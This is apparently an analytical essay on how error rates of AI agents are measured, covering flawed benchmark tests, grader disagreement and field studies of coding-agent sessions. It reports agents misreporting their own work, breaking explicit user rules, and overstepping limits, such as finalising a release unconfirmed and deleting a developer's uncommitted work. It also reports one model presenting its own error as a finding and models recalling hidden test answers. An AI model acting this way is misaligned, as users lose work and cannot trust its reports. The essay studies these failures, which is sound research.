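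For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one problem, the bug report describes a function that ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words that the project's developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

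Three reviewers looked at each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them raised a serious objection, which removed 68.3% of the sample. This rule catches many faults but also removes sound problems. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a sound problem, the rule would discard 27% of the sound ones. Some of the discarded problems were also solvable. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the screened set and had previously solved 16% of the full benchmark, which implies that it solved roughly 8% of the problems the screening would discard.

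The screening left 500 problems, known as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best model passed 80.9% of them, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82. In 49 of these the tests required details specific to one solution, in 26 they checked for features that the description left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

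One report is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the report, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. Another report describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no valid solution could pass them, an agent that solved all the others would have a measured error rate of 16.4%. The best model's was 19.1%. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues shortened the same 500 problems to see whether agents ask questions. Some of the "full" reports in that study therefore lacked information that the tests required, and a simulated user who knew only the report couldn't supply it.

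A model's error rate can fall below the floor if the model already knows what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and correctly named the software release that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. A lower error rate on this benchmark may therefore come from better memory of the answers.

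OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher then made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

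A model can still fail fewer than 30% of the tasks. One that passes 80.3% fails 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review considered broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. Lenient tests account for some of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the first review and 69 according to the engineers. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the first review's count, or 36 by the engineers', that the model passed despite a test or prompt that should supposedly have made it fail. It may have guessed the unstated requirement from the surrounding code or seen the actual fix in training. The reviewers may also have been too harsh.

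How auditors choose tasks affects which faults they find. The review of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that models had failed, so it was more likely to find strict tests than lenient ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another task, the agent's solution must be wrong to pass the tests. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault, which makes outside audits of random samples especially useful.

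Other benchmarks probably have similar problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded four benchmarks in October 2026 and found one sound and three flawed. Four more lacked enough information for a verdict, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### When the agent corrects the key

Grading can still go wrong when the questions are clear and experts write the answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers because the same formula can take many forms, and a model that judges whether two forms match may make mistakes.

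GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex harness with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems. It first appeared to have failed several more, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. If "several" means three, the uncorrected key would have given Astra an error rate of 8%, and three of the four apparent errors would have been mistakes in the key.

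Chandra and colleagues describe checking the answer key where the best agent disagreed with it. This is efficient, but it can't reveal an error that the agent and the expert share, a limit that also applies to Knight and Leveson's reference program.

After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two problems that didn't fully specify their mathematical conventions. The researchers expanded the answer key to accept the conventions that the agents had used, so a future agent that chooses another reasonable convention would still be marked wrong.

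The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The problem's writer knew which equation had generated the curve, and the solution depends on stretching the meaning of some terms in the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers also face slightly imprecise data. But failing it may reflect a different reading of the question as much as a weakness in physics. Astra's 2% error rate therefore comes from one debatable problem in a single run, and a standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in 50 is about 0.1% to 11%.

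### How often experts agree

Much professional work has no numerical answer and no tests to run, so benchmarks rely on human judgement. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time.

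Whether 71% is good enough depends on why the other 29% disagree. Leave ties aside, and suppose that one document in each pair is truly better and that each grader independently recognises it with probability a. Two graders then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which is 71% when a is about 82%. A majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time. On this account, redundancy works for graders much as it works for gates.

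But 71% agreement would also result if neither document were better and 82% of experts preferred one of the two styles. A vote among graders would then identify the more popular style very reliably, and the 18% who preferred the other style wouldn't be making a mistake. One way to distinguish the two cases is to show graders each other's reasons. A grader who missed an arithmetic error will probably change her verdict when a colleague points it out, whereas two graders with different tastes may both keep their verdicts.

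Agreement on vaguer work is probably lower. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found that the tasks in *GDPval* and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The manager's request for "a short note on why these accounts matter" would give graders much more room to differ. Replacing human graders with models may not help, because existing model graders can be biased and can diverge from experts in specialised fields, as RAND notes in a comparison of five ways for models to apply rubrics.

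Human judgement can also differ greatly from automatic test results for the same work. In a 2025 study of 18 software tasks, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge into the project as it stood. In 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and estimated that the maintainers would reject roughly half.

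The maintainers also rejected about a third of a set of human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted. METR allowed for this inconsistency in its estimate. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, so a rejection doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable code. Still, the tests and the maintainers measured different things. SWE-bench Verified can fail working code because a function has the wrong name, and it can pass code that a project's maintainers would not want to keep.

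Experts nevertheless agree well enough for many purposes. If the same graders compare two agents on a reasonable number of tasks and prefer one of them 70% of the time, their inconsistency is unlikely to explain the result. Panels reduce random mistakes, and employers and examiners make useful decisions with graders who are far from unanimous. A company can probably find out whether an agent fails 20% or 40% of the time.

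Threshold theorems require small error rates, which are hard to measure with unreliable graders. If graders give the wrong verdict 18% of the time, an agent with a true error rate of 5% would appear to fail 21.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would appear to fail 18.6%. A researcher would need about 3,800 graded outputs from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 280 if the graders were perfect. If the graders' verdicts differ because of taste, a larger sample would only measure the distribution of tastes more precisely.

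### Graders who revise their standards

The calculation above assumes that a grader's standard stays fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and write criteria for an automatic grader. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add new criteria and redefine old ones, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

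A qualitative study of nine people can't show how much drift changes error rates, but the effect could be large. Suppose the manager reviews 50 customer lists and approves 45. On the last one, she sees a note that two of the customers have given notice. She realises that every list should include this information, rechecks the pile, and finds that only ten do. The measured error rate rises from 10% to at least 80%, although no list has changed.

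She had graded carefully the first time, but she learned something about what she wanted from the agent's output. Chandra and colleagues similarly widened their key after seeing which conventions the agents used, though this made their standard more generous instead of stricter.

Researchers can limit the problem by grading a trial batch, revising the criteria, and then grading everything again without changing the criteria further. This gives a well-defined error rate for those criteria. It doesn't guarantee that next month's user will have the same standard, or that the manager will keep hers once she sees a better list.

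### Two models that tie on one measure and not on another

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by hand against the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each meeting 65% of the rubric's items on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

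The gap suggests that automatic benchmarks miss qualities that Epoch's staff care about, but the October round had only 11 tasks. A 17-point difference could come from just two tasks that one model got almost entirely right and the other almost entirely wrong. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. Both rankings may be correct, since the tasks differ and a model that suits one employer may not suit another.

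Epoch also changes its set of tasks as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test informative but lowers the score. If the charting task had remained as a twelfth task, with equal weight and a full score, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The score could therefore stay the same from one round to the next even if models had improved.

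METR has had to replace its tasks for a similar reason. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test the best agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher suggested that colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks that measure agents' true time horizons through the end of 2026.

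Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of 40 hours, METR would need 6,000 hours of skilled work before testing any models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

A time horizon requires a definition of success, which open-ended tasks may lack. METR therefore used human judgement for some of its new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are strong evidence that agents are weaker at such work than at programming.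 But the standard of usefulness was that of METR's staff at the time, so the 100% failure rate on that task isn't comparable with the rate at which programs fail to run.

### Substitutes for an error rate

If an error rate is hard to define, researchers can measure something else, but the usual alternatives mean different things and combine differently when a task has many steps.

| Measure | What it records | Over a chain of steps |
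|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | How often graders prefer one output to another | Can't be multiplied |
| Rubric score | The share of listed requirements that an output meets | Can't be multiplied |
| Acceptance | Whether the user takes the output as it is | Can be multiplied under strict conditions |
| Cost of repair | The time or money needed to make the output acceptable | Adds up |

Engineers can multiply the success rates of gates because each gate is either right or wrong and the next gate needs only a right output. Even when an agent's steps meet both conditions, a faulty answer key can make the result of this calculation badly wrong. Suppose each of 100 steps has a true error rate of 0.1%, but the key rejects 2% of correct outputs. The agent would complete all 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but multiplying the measured success rates would give 12%.

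A preference rate measures how often graders choose one output over another, not how often the output succeeds. Graders may prefer an agent's work to a professional's 60% of the time whether both are excellent or both are useless, so raising 60% to the tenth power, which gives 0.6%, doesn't give the chance that ten steps succeed. Group preferences can also form a cycle. If three graders rank three notes in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no note is the best.

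Rubric scores also have a different problem, which is that agents with the same average can differ in how often they get a whole task right. Two agents can both average 65% if one meets every requirement on 65% of its tasks and none on the rest, while the other meets 65% of the requirements on every task. If each step must be fully right before the next can begin, the first agent completes three steps 27% of the time and the second never does. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failing mark, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. In one, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment couldn't return an answer, then presented this as a finding about the models.

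Graders can turn a rubric into a single pass or fail. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and human freelancers had completed. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if the agent met every critical one. This rule is much stricter than averaging scores across criteria. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten critical criteria would average 95% but complete only about 60% of its jobs.

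Acceptance by the actual user comes closest to a gate's success rate. If she accepts each step 90% of the time, given that she accepted the steps before it, she accepts all of ten steps about 35% of the time. However, she may accept a list that she barely read, or change her mind later. The calculation also assumes that one bad step ruins the chain, but she has to look at each step to accept or reject it, and she can usually have a bad one corrected at that point. If she looks only at the end, there is just one acceptance to record, so there are no rates for individual steps to multiply.

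Repair time suits open-ended work better than a pass-or-fail count because it allows for partial success and recovery. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of needing a 30-minute repair. If someone notices each fault immediately, the expected repair time is 30 minutes. If nobody notices until the end, and each later step takes another ten minutes to redo, it is about 75 minutes, counting each fault separately. Early misreadings, such as the choice of ranking for the customer list, therefore take the longest to repair. The estimate still depends on what the user regards as a fault, but a change of mind about a greeting adds only a minute to the total, whereas it could turn a success into a failure in a pass-or-fail count.

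Researchers can also measure how much human time an agent saves instead of grading its individual steps. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Gains of this kind don't multiply along a chain either. If half of a project's hours speed up by 1.8 times and the other half don't change, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The pilot also had a target that everyone could measure, the script's running time. For the customer list, researchers would have to time how long the manager takes to get a list she is happy with, including any time she spends explaining what she meant.

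## Case reports and records of agents in use

Benchmark designers know the full instruction and can mark an agent's work against it. Outside benchmarks, researchers usually have to infer what a user meant from any later messages. Case reports and usage logs show how misreadings arise in real work and what people do about them. These sources are much weaker evidence of how often misreadings happen, because people who share their logs aren't typical users and language models do most of the labelling.

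### Two checks that shared a misreading

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) documents a failure in the author's own data pipeline, which compares two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT), and counts the conflicts between them. For example, one may list an object as still in orbit while the other lists it as gone.

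To guard against mistakes, the pipeline calculates each of seven counts twice. A Python program works from the source files, while database queries work from a graph of more than two million statements about the objects. If any pair of counts differs, the pipeline reports an error. On the run that Rovai published, all seven pairs matched, but three counts were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other did not. Both calculations gave 932, but the right figure was about 220.

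GCAT divides an object's history into phases and gives each phase a status code for the event that ended it. The pipeline wrongly treated this code as the object's present state. It had a list of codes that meant "gone" and counted every other code as "in orbit", including the codes for docking, explosion and collision. GCAT's main entry for the spacecraft Gemini 8 ends with its docking to another vehicle, while CelesTrak's entry gives its landing. Both are correct, but the pipeline classed Gemini 8 as still in orbit based on the GCAT entry and reported a conflict. Docking and attachment codes produced 500 of the 932 supposed conflicts.

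Comparing the two calculations could not reveal this. They used different languages and data structures, but both took the meaning of each code from the same list in the same file, so no input could have made them disagree about a code. In N-version programming, separate teams can at least read a specification differently.

Rovai looked at the data again because the results seemed thin, not because any check had failed. The pipeline had interpreted the codes from the values in the data, but GCAT publishes a page that defines them. According to that page, a docking code marks the end of a record and doesn't give the object's location. Correcting the list reduced the count to 261.

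The correction contained another misreading, treating all exploded and collided objects as destroyed. Under GCAT's definitions, an object can survive a collision, and an exploded one continues as a piece of debris. GCAT lists these later phases in a separate file that the pipeline had never read. Using that file removed 42 conflicts and added one, leaving 220. Rovai had built three new checks after finding the first error, but none flagged the second. One displayed most of the affected objects in a table, but Rovai took it as confirmation.

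People wrote this pipeline, so Rovai also tested whether AI models would write a better check. He gave three Claude models the faulty code and had them write a second version of the calculation 75 times, sometimes with instructions to share no code with the first. Seventy-two of these versions returned 932. When the prompt included GCAT's definitions, 29 of 30 still did. Only one version would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the unclassified codes.

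This experiment covers one task and one family of models. The models could also see the faulty version, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would misread the codes otherwise. Rovai acknowledges that a single case can't show how often shared definitions defeat a check.

### What people leave out of their requests

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) based NoisyToolBench, the benchmark in *Learning to Ask*, on an analysis of what they call real-world instructions. Ten volunteers each wrote one request for each of 100 software tools. Of the requests with problems, 56% lacked necessary information, 11% could refer to more than one thing, 17% contained errors and 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do. The paper doesn't give the number of problematic requests, but no total below 150 fits these percentages, so at least 15% of the 1,000 requests had a problem. However, the volunteers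 didn't need the results, and someone who really has to get up at six is less likely to ask for an alarm without giving the time.

Requests from real work are often brief. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined the first message in 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with a little context such as a link or a date. In just 5%, the developer explained how the software should behave instead, or why they wanted the feature. Only 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro contain as little information as the messages in the 88% group.

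A brief request can still be clear, because the agent can read the code. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, and seven models solved an average of 40% of the rewritten tasks, compared with 47% of the originals. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised success by eight percentage points, while including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

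This loss is much smaller than in most of the experiments that deleted information, which supports the view that those experiments are closer to stress tests. Developers seem to leave out many details that an agent can find or doesn't need. But a request can also grow during a session. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark based on real sessions, the strongest models' success rates roughly halved when a simulated user revealed requirements gradually.

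The log study by Wen and colleagues can't show how often questions to research agents have gaps, because it covers only conversations in which the researcher had reworded the question. Some researchers may also have worked out what they wanted only after reading the first answer, so their first question wouldn't have left out anything they had in mind at the time.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

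Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but Claude Code's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions. New users interrupted the agent's response to about 5% of their messages, and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

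*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite balance in almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Across all the agents studied, agents asked questions more often when users wanted code written or changed (6.8% of turns) than when users wanted an explanation or tests (2.7%).

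Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a built-in tool for asking questions, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic counts a wider range of stops. It had Claude classify them by reason, and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, while only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check these labels. The users also differ. Finally, Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent asks when it should.

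Neither study shows whether agents ask too little, because that depends on how many turns need a question. An agent that asks in 3% of turns may be asking exactly when it should if only 3% of turns need a question, but if 10% do, it fails to ask in at least 70% of those. In AM-BENCH, agents asked in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, which is compatible with 3% in ordinary use if most turns have a clear goal.

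### Misread requests and broken rules

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied breakdowns that led a developer to object. They used a model to search 20,574 real sessions, and it found 16,118 breakdowns. The table shows the most common kinds, and a breakdown can belong to more than one.

| What the agent did | All breakdowns | In code editors | On the command line |
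|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. Misreadings of underspecified requests make up about 12% of all breakdowns.

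Broken rules are a different problem because the developer had stated the rule. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to. A clarifying question might have prevented the pagination mistake, but it wouldn't help when an agent disregards instructions it already has. Running several copies might help if they break rules at random, but the logs usually contain only one attempt at each request, so they can't be used to test this.

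Most breakdowns only wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved agents that crossed an explicit limit, which makes them poor examples of ambiguity. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In a less severe case, an agent put the wrong page on a live website. This resembles the wrong-object mistakes in Ji and colleagues' experiment, though an agent could also make this error when the request is clear.

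It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or disregarded it. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a user asked the agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The user evidently thought the request was clear, but the agent may have taken it to mean that the installation steps needed testing first.

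Human labellers have the same difficulty. When two researchers labelled 100 of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' study, they agreed on the cause in 65% of cases. The model's cause label matched their final decision in 72%. Its severity label matched in only 64%, so the true number of cases with lasting damage could be well above or below 11.

The studies also differ on how often agents go wrong. Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns on the command line and 13 in code editors. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of turns with Claude Code, even though Tang and colleagues' data include an earlier release of the same collection. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as pushback, and a user may push back several times over one breakdown. Their labelling model's results also differed from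 the human labels 21% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

Broken rules appear to be much more common in these records than in the experiments, partly because Tang and colleagues count them as a share of breakdowns, not of all work. They are the most common complaint in that data, and the figures imply roughly 2.5 broken rules per 100 user turns on the command line and 4 in code editors. In AM-BENCH, agents with the full instruction broke a rule in only 1.3% of runs. Real sessions also accumulate rules over many messages, so an agent has more of them to forget.

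### Failed runs with several agents

*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* covers systems in which several agents work together. Four annotators studied five such systems on more than 150 tasks and identified 18 kinds of failure in four groups. One group, "specification ambiguities and misalignment", includes more than unclear wording, as its name suggests, so the number of failures in this group would overstate how often ambiguity was the cause.

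A later version of the taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, the first of which is "specification issues". Its annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This high score shows only that they applied the labels consistently. Testing whether a specification caused a failure would require clarifying the specification and running the system again. The tasks also came from benchmarks, so the results don't show how often users give unclear instructions.

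Models are less reliable at this kind of labelling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether models could classify errors from complete debates between agents. The models sometimes recognised broad categories but did especially badly on specific errors, such as those that required tracing a failure to a particular turn. Tang and colleagues gave their model more structured evidence, but this result is still a reason to trust their broad categories more than their finer distinctions.

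### Misreadings that leave no record

If the manager never notices that her list ranks customers by revenue instead of orders, she won't object, and Tang and colleagues' method will find no breakdown. Other users notice a mistake and fix it without objecting. Baumann and colleagues also miss sessions where the developer abandoned all the agent's work, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code.

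Such silence appears to be common in ordinary chatbot conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. By its labels, something had gone wrong in 63% of them, and in 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one very common type of failure, which they call the silent mismatch, the chatbot addresses a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

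The 79% figure probably overstates how often people overlook a failure. In most of the conversations the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no visible sign. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models and found far fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, as expected, because the simulated conversations ended before any user could reply.

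The labelling model also has to infer what each user wanted. It can detect a mismatch when the wording makes the user's goal clear. But if the agent interprets "our top customers" as those who bring in the most revenue, the labelling model will probably do the same and record a success. To find these cases, researchers would have to show users a random sample of the finished work, point out the choices the agent made, and ask whether they had wanted those choices.
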